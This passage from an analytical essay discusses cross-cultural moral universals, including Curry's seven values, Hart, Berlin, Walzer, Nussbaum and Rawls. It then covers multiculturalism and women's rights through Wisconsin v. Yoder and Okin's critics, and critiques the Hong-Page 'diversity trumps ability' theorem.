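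Curry and colleagues argue that most of the gaps reflect what the anthropologists happened to write down, and they did find more of the rules in societies that had more paragraphs written about them. This is plausible, but a gap doesn't show that a society shared the rule. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and morality, warns that databases of coded ethnographies are missing information in systematic ways. Random omissions would do little harm, but anthropologists may have been quicker to record customs that struck them as exotic, or may have talked mostly to men.

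### Agreement in the abstract

The seven categories are broad, and people who agree on one of them may disagree about what to do. The coders counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise as reciprocity. A society that requires killings to be avenged and a society that forgives killers who repent would therefore both count as valuing reciprocity. Respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues also noticed that who could own what varied considerably, and in some places people could own other people, so a slaveholding society might count as respecting property.

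Even two people in the same experiment can disagree about what is fair. In comments published with the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The pair could split their earnings equally or in proportion to the work. Although both presumably believed in fairness, the player who did more work thought the proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares.

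Societies may also rank the same values differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the wider group in some places and after it in others, but their method couldn't measure this. The philosopher David Wong points out in another comment that such disagreements occur even within one tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and disapproved of stealing. But Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with following his father.

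The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that the list is too short. He thinks people anywhere in the world would condemn you for punching somebody in the face, yet the seven rules don't include one against hitting people. He also doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one. Curry and colleagues reply that people condemn harm only when it is uncooperative, since people accept it as punishment or in self-defence. They suggest that rules about corpses might protect others from infection. But that can't fully explain the custom of the Callatiae, which was not the more hygienic of the two.

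A list of moral principles drawn from a theory tends to miss what the theory doesn't cover. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of universal moral foundations cover everything that matters morally to people outside the West, and looks for categories in ancient lists of acts that people believed the gods punished.

### Counting words in 256 societies

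In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and had a computer count those words in 9,653 paragraphs. They estimated how many societies held each value by comparing the word counts with the earlier hand coding.

| Value | Original 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60 societies, predicted from words | Other 196 societies, predicted from words |
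|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the word lists add generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The word counts produce many false alarms. Human coders found family values in 138 paragraphs from the original societies. The computer flagged 579, of which only 110 were correct. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that it probably does so to a similar degree in the other 196 societies, where the scores are much the same, and conclude that the values are about as common there. But nobody has coded those societies by hand, so it remains an assumption that the overestimate is similar.

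The method also can't distinguish praise from blame, because "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. So it shows that anthropologists everywhere mention families, groups and property when they write about ethics, but it adds little to the earlier evidence that people everywhere approve of the same things.

The most interesting results come from paragraphs the researchers read themselves. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are great healers. Another denied that the Navajo feel obliged to return gifts, and recalled a man who thanked him by saying "you can do it again some day". Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses.

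Alfano and colleagues think these cases show the seven values competing with one another, so that daring, for example, outweighs property. That fits the cattle thieves, but it fits the !Kung less well, since they don't seem to have admired brave fighters and merely admired something else more. Also, if we may explain every exception by saying that another value on the list outweighed the missing one, it's hard to say what would count as a real exception.

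*Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) analysed two datasets, covering 23 countries and 57 samples, on whether it is acceptable to harm someone for the greater good. People were generally more willing to accept such harm when it didn't require personal force, as when someone pulls a lever instead of pushing a person. This pattern is shared, but two countries could both show it and still disagree about whether pulling the lever is right.

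Judgements about everyday conduct differ more visibly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports that people in the same society mostly agree about how to behave in an office or a park, but that their standards can differ a great deal from those of other societies. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) used repeated international surveys and found that moral norms are changing in a similar pattern around the world, although the surveys cover poorer countries less well. What all cultures accept may therefore be different in a century, though any principles that bind all cultures presumably wouldn't change with it.

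### What might bind everyone?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to derive a core from a few plain facts. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he observed that people are easily hurt, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat generous and often weak-willed, and that food and shelter are limited. To survive together, they need rules that restrict violence, some form of property, reliable promises, and penalties for breaking the rules. If we had shells that no weapon could pierce, we would have much less need for a rule against killing. Hart called these requirements the minimum content of natural law.

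Hart's rules resemble the ones that Curry and colleagues looked for, and his argument helps to explain why they are so common. It also gives almost everyone a reason to want such rules, since almost everyone wants to live. But the rules needn't protect everyone, and Hart recognised that societies have survived for centuries while denying their protection to slaves. A moral core based on what a society needs to survive may therefore exclude the people who most need protection.

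Berlin bases the shared moral core on what we can recognise as human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view by comparing values to faces, which vary enormously, although we can tell a human face from a non-human one without a formula for the difference. Berlin thought human values similarly vary within a common horizon. He could understand people who worshipped trees because the trees were sacred to a goddess or stood for fertility. If their only reason was that trees are made of wood, he wouldn't know what they meant.

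But understanding a value is different from approving of it. Berlin thought he could understand how someone might become a Nazi, and he detested Nazism. So we can't tell from the horizon alone which practices are wrong. Berlin's further principles give more guidance. He held that our first obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, and he wrote of "an absolute right to refuse to behave inhumanly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* describes this right as hard to reconcile with his usual advice to balance values against each other.

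The political theorist Jonathan Riley combines these ideas by reading the horizon itself as moral. On his reading, it gives priority to human survival, the rules of decency that survival requires, and a small set of human rights that protect some personal liberty. Conflicts between incommensurable values then occur within these limits. Riley argues that a value pluralist can still rank survival and rights above everything else because people can sometimes compare incommensurable values reasonably, which is much the same reply Berlin and Williams gave Crowder.

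The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two ways in which Berlin might have thought values objective, which correspond roughly to the two meanings of a shared core. Liberty might be an objective value because people in fact care about it and would be miserable without it, or because human nature makes it good for them. Only the second gives us much of an answer to a ruler who says his subjects have never asked for liberty.

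The American political philosopher Michael Walzer doubts that we can build morality up from a core. In *Thick and Thin* (1994) he recalls watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Although he had never lived under their government, he knew at once that they wanted an end to lies and arbitrary arrests. But he wouldn't have expected to agree with them about how to run a health service. For Walzer, morality is "thick" from the start, full of the history and habits of a particular people. Its "thin" part becomes visible in a crisis, when outsiders recognise it, and consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny.

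Martha Nussbaum's core is much larger. She lists ten central capabilities, things that people should be able to do or be, and holds that a life lacking any one of them falls short of human dignity. They include living to a normal age, being healthy, moving about safely, thinking and imagining freely, forming attachments, playing, and taking part in political decisions. In her view, a society owes each person enough of every capability, but people may choose not to use them. A fasting monk, unlike a starving man, could be well nourished if he chose. Different cultures may also provide the same capability in different ways.

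The choice of core matters, as the five honour-loving islands from the discussion of value pluralism show. Most people there are not allowed to speak in public. The islanders pass Hart's test if they control violence and keep their promises. Walzer might hesitate over whether the ban on speaking amounts to tyranny. They clearly fail Nussbaum's test, since most of them have no say in how they live. A larger core excludes more of the world's cultural variety. Nussbaum bases her list on what each person needs, so it isn't mistaken just because fewer cultures satisfy it, but she can't rely on existing agreement to support it.

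### Agreeing on rules for different reasons

While the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) warned that any list of universal rights might simply express the values of Western Europe and America. It put forward three principles. The first is that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. The second is that scientists have found no way to rank cultures by quality. The third is that standards and values are "relative to the culture from which they derive", so a declaration based on one culture's moral code can't apply to all of humanity.

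The authors had good reason to worry, since colonial powers had used talk of civilisation to justify taking other people's land and labour. But the argument doesn't work as it stands, because if science can't rank cultures, it can't show that a tolerant culture is better than a conquering one. The statement also condemns exploitation without suggesting that this is only an American opinion. In places it even points towards a shared core, saying that Westerners have overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures" and that people of very different cultures understand and seek freedom.

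The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a declaration that called on anthropologists to defend human rights. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, although it appeared under the Executive Board's name. The 2020 statement describes human rights as inherent in human existence, but maintains that earlier attempts to write them down were bound to particular cultures.

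One can hold both views by separating a rule from the reasons people give for it. John Rawls used this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to explain how citizens of a democracy with different religions could still agree about justice, an agreement he called an overlapping consensus. Its core is political, chiefly equal basic liberties and fair terms of cooperation, because citizens should be able to justify to each other how they use their power over each other. Each group supports this core for its own moral reasons, so the agreement, unlike a truce, can survive one group becoming stronger. Rawls proposed a shorter list for the world as a whole, which includes security, subsistence and freedom from slavery but not democracy.

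In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) extends the overlapping consensus to whole civilisations. He quotes the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only true one but could still agree on practical matters with people who were just as certain of a different one. Taylor accepts part of the anthropologists' warning, because he thinks the language of rights has roots in Western history. Many societies have considered it wrong to kill, but "I have a right to life" adds that the protection belongs to me, so I can help to enforce it and can in principle give it up.

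Taylor therefore looks for agreement on how people should behave and lets each culture give its own reasons. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports his example of Buddhists, whose reverence for life leads them to protect people much as Western believers in human rights do. Unlike the Greeks and the Callatiae in Herodotus's story, who followed the same principle in different ways, Taylor's Buddhists and Westerners act similarly on different principles.

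The different reasons may still matter when a new case comes up. Suppose a dying woman asks her doctor to end her life. Someone who objects to killing because it violates a right may think she can waive that right. Someone who objects out of reverence for life may think her consent makes no difference. Their agreement that murder is wrong doesn't settle whether the doctor should help her die. A consensus of Taylor's kind is therefore likely to be firmest on familiar wrongs, such as torture and massacre, where Walzer also finds his thin morality.

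The Carnegie Council also reports Donald Emmerson's objection that people in authoritarian states have little freedom to reach a consensus. If only the government may speak for a culture, we can't tell whether its members accept a rule or merely obey it. The same doubt applies to the ethnographies, in which a few informants often speak for everyone.

Taylor's proposal concerns what cultures could accept, so it doesn't prove that any norm binds those who reject it. But people who join such a consensus needn't think its norms bind only those who join. Maritain believed in human rights because of his view of human nature, so on his view a government that withdrew from the agreement would still have the same duties, and a Buddhist could agree for her own reasons.

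## What should give way when a culture breaks a shared principle?

Suppose a small people with its own language and religion marries off girls at thirteen, whether or not the girls agree, and its elders believe their way of life would die out without the custom. Someone who values cultural diversity has to decide whether that value counts at all in favor of the marriages.

One answer is that variety is good only among ways of life that respect basic rights. Article 4 of UNESCO's declaration has this structure. Another answer is that variety is one good among several. The possible loss of a culture then counts in favour of a custom such as forced marriage, although the harm to the girls will usually count for much more. A third answer is that variety is valuable only when the practices that make it up are worthwhile, as Raz holds for options and Livermore for experiences. On this view, forced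 marriage adds nothing to the variety worth having.

Weighing can make the case for banning the marriages depend on how many other cultures there are. Suppose a ban would destroy the culture but spare the girls a loss of 0.5 units of wellbeing. With the bonus for variety that levels off, the ban would be right in a world with ten cultures, where losing one reduces the bonus by about 0.02 units, and wrong in a world with two, where it reduces the bonus by 1. But a girl's claim not to be forced into marriage surely doesn't depend on the number of cultures. A defender of weighing can give the right so much weight that variety never outweighs it, but then the view has the same implications as the boundary.

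A custom can violate nobody's rights and still not be worthwhile, so requiring practices to respect rights is different from requiring them to be worthwhile. Suppose some adults freely join a brotherhood whose members spend their evenings insulting each other. The brotherhood can count towards valuable variety if rights are the only limit, but if practices must be worthwhile, somebody first has to find something good in it. Outsiders may judge this badly, as they might under Musschenga's proposal for preserving minority cultures. A government can avoid judging whether a practice is worthwhile when it decides what to forbid, because people are entitled to do worthless things, but this is harder to avoid when it decides what to subsidise.

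Variety therefore seems to give no support to violating a basic right, but it can matter to how a government ends the violation. Officials could send the community's children to distant boarding schools, or annul the marriages and help the women who already oppose them. The second option leaves the community's language and religion alone, so anyone who values variety has an extra reason to prefer it. The elders may also be wrong about what their culture needs, since a culture can survive the loss of a custom, as French culture did when duelling ended.

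### The Amish and the ninth grade

A boundary helps less when both sides can appeal to rights. The best-known American example began when three fathers in Wisconsin refused to send their children to high school. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* names them as Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, of the Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, of the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. State law required children to attend school until 16. The children, aged 14 and 15, had finished eighth grade, which the Amish accepted as enough to read the Bible and run a farm. The parents thought high school would teach competition and worldly success and take their children away from the community just when they should be learning its work and its faith. They also believed sending them to high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's.

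A county court fined each father $5. The Wisconsin Supreme Court overturned the convictions, and in 1972 the United States Supreme Court agreed. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had a strong interest in education, but he held that this interest did not override all others. He found that the Amish objection was sincere and religious, and that the law seriously burdened their religious practice. The state wanted to prepare children to take part in democracy and to support themselves. Burger thought one or two more years of school would do little for either aim, because Amish teenagers learned by working and their communities had long supported themselves. The Court therefore exempted Amish children from school after eighth grade.

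Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the majority about Yoder, whose daughter Frieda had testified that she shared the religious objection to high school. But nobody had asked Miller's daughter or Yutzy's son, and Douglas wanted the lower courts to hear them. He wrote that children "themselves have constitutionally protectible interests" (quoted in Foster 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*). A child who wanted to be a pianist or an oceanographer would have to break with the Amish. Burger answered that the state had prosecuted the parents and had never argued that they were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes. LegalFly's *Wisconsin v Yoder* notes that the Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in 1990, but the Court relied on it again in 2025, in a case about parents who objected to certain storybooks.

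Cultural diversity was a minor consideration in this decision. Burger remarked that religious orders preserved important values of Western civilisation in the Middle Ages by withdrawing from the world, which resembles Mill's argument for experiments in living. But he also held that only a religious way of life could qualify for the exemption. If the Amish had merely rejected modern values, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did when he moved to Walden Pond, they would have had no claim.

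Religious freedom protects believers whether their beliefs are common or rare. If diversity had been the reason for the exemption instead, Thoreau might have had a better claim than the Amish, because his way of life was rarer, and the Amish claim would weaken as their numbers grew.

Both sides of the case can also appeal to diversity. Exempting the Amish helps to preserve a distinctive community. Yet Douglas feared that a child whose parents kept her out of high school would never enter "the new and amazing world of diversity that we have today". Preserving variety among communities can reduce the variety of lives open to a particular child. Variety among communities gives other Americans a reason to be glad that the Amish are there, and perhaps to accept some expense for them, but it doesn't determine how much schooling a fourteen-year-old needs.

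### Who gains from a group's rights?

Douglas worried that a family's freedom might really be the parents' freedom. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a similar argument about women in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998). She discusses the rights that minorities claim as groups, such as guaranteed political representation, public money for their schools, and exemptions from general laws. She observes that religious and cultural groups often most want to control the law of marriage, divorce, child custody and inheritance. These rules affect women's lives more than men's, and the people who speak for the group are usually men. A right meant to protect the group from outsiders can therefore strengthen men's control over women within it.

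As evidence, Okin cites a legal scholar's survey of minorities' claims in Britain. A few had nothing to do with gender, such as a Sikh's wish to ride a motorcycle in a turban instead of a helmet. Most concerned practices like forced marriage and divorce rules that favoured husbands. The survey is good evidence that disputes over culture tend to be about women, but weaker evidence for her larger claim that controlling women is a principal aim of most cultures, since customs that nobody objects to don't end up in court.

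Kymlicka already limits group rights, with some exceptions, to groups that respect their members' basic liberties and don't discriminate by sex. Okin replies that the worst discrimination often happens at home, where the authorities don't see it. In 1996 an Iraqi immigrant in the American Midwest asked the police to find his missing daughter. He told them he had married off the girl and her sister, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two friends in their late twenties. The police arrested him and both husbands, but they would probably never have heard of the marriages if he hadn't told them. Okin also thinks that virtually no culture, including the majority's, would pass Kymlicka's test if it covered what happens at home.

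Okin concludes that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out as its members integrated or, preferably, if it changed. Several critics read this as a call to eliminate cultures. Okin denies this in *Susan Okin Responds* and says she objects only to special rights meant to keep a culture going. She wants governments to talk separately to the women of a group before granting it such rights, especially to the young women, since older women may owe their standing to having kept the rules and taught them to their grandchildren.

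Her critics also object to how she describes minorities. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha complains that her focus on criminal cases such as kidnapping and wife-murder makes migrant cultures look uniform. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, agrees with her about forced marriage and the cutting of girls, which he considers evil on any moral view, but thinks most cases are less clear. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. A Frenchwoman who saw the scarf only as submission would have misunderstood them. Parekh also warns that a community under constant attack tends to unite in its own defense, which makes reform harder.

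Parekh is less convincing about women who, he reports, freely have a clitoridectomy after their last child to remind themselves that they are now mothers first. Okin would suggest that they see a psychiatrist or a marriage counsellor before a surgeon, as she would to a man who wanted his penis removed for the same reason. Parekh calls it patronising to assume that women who reject feminism have been indoctrinated, yet he admits that they often have been. That admission supports Okin's proposal to ask the women themselves, in private and more than once.

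Much of the disagreement would disappear if people asked about particular rights instead of whole cultures. Even in a very patriarchal community, a right to street signs in a minority language gives men no power over their wives, while a right to run the community's own divorce courts may give them a great deal. Spinner-Halev, in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, finds the feminist argument most persuasive against this kind of self-government, because such arrangements give authority to particular leaders. Okin's argument is a good reason to refuse such powers, or to grant them only with strong protection for women, but it is not a good reason to refuse minority-language street signs.

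### Equal laws and the freedom to leave

Brian Barry would give no group special rights. Chung's *Citizenship and the accommodation of cultural minorities* (2013) describes him as holding that the ordinary rights of citizens are enough for minorities too. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry argued against most exemptions. If a law's purpose is good enough, the law should normally apply to everyone, and if its purpose is too weak to justify burdening a minority, the law should usually be repealed. For example, if two more years of school matter to children, Amish children need them too, and if they don't, Wisconsin shouldn't have required them of anyone.

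An Amish girl may not want to spend her life on a farm, and the law is supposed to give her the choice, even if the two years would matter less to her there. Barry's dilemma therefore works well for children, but less well where a country can't avoid favouring one group. Chung points out that Britain has public holidays at Christmas and Easter but not at Eid or Rosh Hashanah. Few people would want to abolish the Christmas holiday, and closing schools for every festival would leave little time for lessons. Letting a Muslim pupil stay at home for Eid seems a sensible exemption from a good attendance rule. Chung thinks Barry underestimates what culture means to people and is closer to the multiculturalists than he admits.

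The political theorist Chandran Kukathas also rejects special rights for groups, but he wants the state to leave groups alone, including those that don't value liberty. He cares whether members acquiesce in the group's way of life and are free to leave. Okin reports his example of immigrant parents who force a daughter to marry. Kukathas thinks the state should annul the marriage if she appeals to it, because the parents have no right to make the wider society enforce their norms. But he considers the community "entitled to try to live by their ways" until she appeals.

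The chance to appeal would do little for a thirteen-year-old bride, who may not know she has it and may lose everyone she loves if she uses it. Okin adds that Kukathas contradicts his own reasoning. He opposes special rights for groups partly because leaders and ordinary members can have different interests, but that is an equally good reason not to let leaders govern members without outside interference. Members without enough schooling may also lack the real chance to leave that Galston asks for. Amish teenagers who leave school after eighth grade are legally free to leave the community, but they will have trouble entering careers that require more education, such as oceanography.

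*Multiculturalism and feminism* (Reitman, 2005) notes that Kukathas reversed Okin's question by asking whether feminism is bad for multiculturalism. His best argument is that governments are dangerous too. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Canada took Indigenous children from their parents and put them in residential schools, supposedly for their own good, and many of them suffered abuse or died there. This history is a strong reason to limit what officials may do to families, but it doesn't justify waiting to protect a child until the child finds a lawyer.

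### Whose values open the conversation?

Parekh thinks that no single principle can settle these disputes and that the majority and the minority have to talk, starting from what he calls the society's operative public values. Kulenović (2005) explains in *Iskrivljena logika međukulturalnoga vrednovanja* that these values appear in the constitution, in ordinary laws and in the unwritten norms of civic life. As one example of an unwritten norm, Parekh describes a visiting professor from Pakistan whose British hosts told him not to ask students to do his weekly shopping.

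When a custom offends these values, its defenders can first argue that their culture requires it and, if that fails, that their way of life depends on it. If the majority still objects, they can appeal to values that the majority shares or could come to share. French Muslims did this by pointing out that schools had never complained about pupils wearing a Christian cross. Because this kind of argument depends on consistency, it can change the majority's mind as well as the minority's. But if nobody changes their mind and a decision can't wait, Parekh lets the society's operative values prevail.

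One objection is that this favours the majority, whose members grew up with the values from which the discussion begins. Newcomers must explain themselves, often in a second language, and lose if they fail to persuade. Kulenović agrees that the two sides are on unequal terms, but he criticises Parekh for treating the constitution as merely the majority's culture. A right to leave a marriage protects a woman from the minority as much as from the majority, and the minority's leaders shouldn't be able to negotiate it away.

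Kulenović's objection is a good one for basic rights, but it applies less to shopping and bus fares, where there is no deeper principle to appeal to and local habit is a reasonable place to start. In practice, Parekh also sets limits that he doesn't leave to discussion. Merry (2005), in *Embedded Identities and Dialogic Consensus*, quotes Parekh's insistence that no custom may do children "irreversible harm" and that women must have equal treatment. But Merry complains that Parekh treats the parents' culture as if it already belonged to their children. A fourteen-year-old might have no one to speak for her in a discussion between the Amish and the state of Wisconsin.

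People who accept the same principle may still disagree about what it requires. Everyone in *Yoder* agreed that children should receive an education. Burger took this to mean preparing them for the life they would probably lead, while Douglas wanted to prepare them for any life they might choose. Both interpretations are reasonable, and someone had to choose between them. A judge also has to know what Amish teenagers learn on a farm to tell whether they are receiving an education. Deveaux (2002) observes that many philosophers think the actual moral differences between groups should have no bearing on what justice requires, which may be right about the principle itself but not about how to apply it.

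Members of a culture usually know best what a custom means and what they would lose without it. That doesn't entitle their leaders to decide what the custom may do to other members, any more than a company's directors may decide what counts as a safe factory. In a democracy, courts and legislatures have to decide, because someone must and citizens can challenge them. But their authority doesn't make them right, and they should hear first from the people the custom affects most. If those people are children, a hearing may not be enough, because a girl asked about high school in front of her father may not say what she thinks. In that case, it makes sense to prefer the interpretation that is easier to undo. Someone who stays at school until 16 can still take up farming. An Amish adult who missed high school can still take evening classes, though with more difficulty, but a girl whose parents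 forced her to marry at thirteen can't get those years back.

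## Do groups with different viewpoints solve problems better?

UNESCO's declaration calls cultural diversity a source of innovation. A common argument for this is that people from different cultures think differently, and that groups whose members think differently solve problems better. The second claim is about viewpoint diversity, and its best-known support is a mathematical model.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants to work on a hard problem. It could hire twenty of the top scorers or twenty people picked at random. Hong and Page describe conditions in which the random group does better, contrary to what most of us would expect, and summarise the result as "diversity trumps ability". Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise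 in Epistemic Communities*, mention that the result was cited by supporters of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces.

### Searching a ring

In the model, the possible solutions to a problem are 2,000 points arranged in a ring. Each point has a random height up to 100, and higher is better. A solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Suppose a solver with the steps 3, 7 and 12 starts at point 100. She looks at point 103 and moves there if it is higher. She then looks 7 points ahead of wherever she is, then 12, then 3 again, and stops when none of her steps leads higher. Her score is the average height at which she stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

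In a team, one member searches until she is stuck, the next continues from where she stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a better solution.

Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings. On each ring, they compared a team of the nine solvers with the highest individual scores with a team of nine solvers picked at random. The random teams reached an average height of 94.82, and the teams of top scorers reached 92.53. The random team did better on 97.6% of the rings.

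The best solvers lose to the random team because they are too similar. On one of the rings that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best solvers had the steps 4 and 12, and the whole team had only five different steps. A random solver lacks any given step with a probability of 3/4, so the chance that nine random solvers all lack it is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. On average, then, a random team has about 11 of the 12 steps. A team gets stuck only where every member is stuck. The team of the best solvers therefore gets stuck at any point that is higher than the five points its steps can reach, while the random team usually gets stuck only at a point that is higher than about eleven others.

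But the solvers in this model barely differ in ability. Hong and Page report one run in which the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Working alone, the ten best averaged 87.1 and ten random solvers averaged 85.6, so picking at random lowered average individual ability by only 1.5 points. The applicants in the hiring story score between 60% and 90%. Nothing in the model suggests that an organisation could replace applicants who score 90% with applicants who score 60% and lose so little.

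### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Hong and Page also offer a theorem to explain the simulation. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) gives an example with only four possible solutions and three solvers.

| Starting solution | Value | Ada stops at | Ben stops at | Cleo stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
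| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Ada's average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Ben and Cleo each average about 0.69, so Ada is the best solver. A hundred copies of Ada would also average 0.75, because each copy would get stuck at B just as she does.

Ada and Ben together always reach D. If they start at A, Ada moves to B, Ben moves from B to C, and Ada moves from C to D. Neither could get from A to D alone. Page means this kind of gain when he says in *Making the Difference* (2007) that the benefit comes from combining different tools, not merely from spreading risk.

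Cleo is as good as Ben and also differs from Ada, but she doesn't help Ada. Together they get stuck at B, and their average is still 0.75. Difference helps only if the new member can move the team on from a point where it would otherwise stop.

In this example, which a critic of the theorem designed, Ben and Cleo together have a better average than Ada, the best solver. As a team they reach C from A, B and C, and they reach D only if they start there, so their average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1)/4, or about 0.81. Romaniega's remark that a team without Ada can't outperform her is true if the aim is to reach D, since Ada also gets there from C.

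### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs these assumptions, all of which hold for Ada, Ben and Cleo:

1. All solvers rank the solutions in the same way, and one solution is the best.
2. No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver who has stopped gets no further by trying again.
3. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
4. For any solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
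5. One solver has a higher average than all the others.
6. A team stops only where every member is stuck.
7. There is an unlimited supply of copies of each solver, and several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy.

Hong and Page then draw one group at random. They form a second group of the same size by drawing a much larger pool at random and selecting its best members. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are group and pool sizes for which the random group outperforms the group of best members.

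The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and the first is the best. Fifty throws determine the random group. The chance that any face is missing is less than one in a thousand, so the group almost certainly contains all six solvers, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. The group of top solvers is the best fifty from 10,000 throws. The first face will come up about 1,667 times, so all fifty are copies of the first solver, who sometimes gets stuck, and they do worse than the random group.

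The assumption that all solvers rank solutions alike is reasonable for some problems, such as Hong and Page's example of designing an efficient petrol engine, because engineers can measure efficiency. But Romaniega points out that political philosophers such as John Rawls expect reasonable people to disagree about what a good life is, and it is hard to see how a relay would work if one member thought another's change made the solution worse. The same difficulty arises for moral questions, where people often disagree about which answers are better.

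Even when a problem has a correct answer, people may not recognise it. The experiment in *The more the merrier?* used two types of hard problem, and fewer than a fifth of the participants solved each type. Among those who failed, 88% accepted a correct solution to one type when they saw it, but only 36% did for the other. A team working on the second type might well find the right answer and then reject it.

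### Clones, ties and hostility

Thompson found a mistake in the theorem as Hong and Page published it. They required that some solver would move from any solution that wasn't the best, but forgot to require that the move be an improvement. If B and C are equally good, one solver may move from B to C and another from C back to B, so the team never reaches D, the best solution. Thompson therefore adds the assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

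Page replied in 2015 that his book had already included the condition that somebody be able to find a solution of higher value. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a rule for breaking ties is enough, since shoppers who are indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still buy something. Romaniega objects to Kuehn's answer because choosing between B and C doesn't get anyone to D. He also thinks Page's book states its condition less clearly than Page remembers. But he accepts that the theorem holds if somebody can always find a strictly better solution, so this mistake is not a good reason to reject it.

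Thompson's more important complaint is that the corrected theorem is trivial. It should surprise nobody that a group containing the best solver and every other solver does better than the best solver alone. The political theorists Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reply that every theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premises but can still surprise people. They also quote Page's reply to critics that he and Hong were only trying to identify conditions sufficient for diverse groups to win, not to prove that such groups always win, which would be impossible.

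Both replies are fair, but neither supports the hiring story. An employer has to choose between twenty very good applicants and twenty random ones, whereas the theorem compares a group that has at least one of everybody it needs with a crowd of identical copies of one person. Thompson adds that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten human painters would divide up the walls. The employer therefore can't use the theorem to decide whom to hire, and Page went too far when he wrote in his book that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true" (quoted in Thompson).

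The simulation is better evidence, because it needs no copies and compares the two kinds of team that the employer could hire. Thompson ran it too and got the same result, but she attributes it to randomness instead of diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. She argues that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should beat random ones, but in her tests they did worse than the typical random team.

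Thompson measured diversity as Hong and Page did, by comparing two solvers' steps position by position. By this measure, a solver with the steps 1, 2, 3 and a solver with the steps 3, 1, 2 are as different as possible, though they have exactly the same steps. She also points out that one could call the same number "hostility", since it measures how often two solvers disagree, and conclude that employers should hire people who are hostile to each other.

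The joke is a fair objection to Hong and Page's measure, but Thompson's own data suggest a better one, which is the number of different steps a team has. She lists ten of the best solvers and ten random ones from a version with steps of up to 20. The two teams get similar scores on Hong and Page's measure, 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. But the team of the best has only 10 of the 20 possible steps, while the random team has 19. Grim and colleagues tested teams deliberately chosen to cover as many steps as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. So random teams do well because they happen to have many different steps, not because of randomness itself.

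### When the best individuals win

In most problems, presumably, a good solution usually has other good solutions near it. For example, a loaf baked for 41 minutes will be about as good as one baked for 40. On Hong and Page's ring, adjacent solutions can differ widely in quality, as if 40 minutes produced a decent loaf, 41 a burnt one and 42 the best possible.

Grim and colleagues add that nobody can be an expert on a completely random ring. The solvers who do best on one ring do no better than anyone else on the next, so they were just lucky. By contrast, we would expect someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars to judge next year's too.

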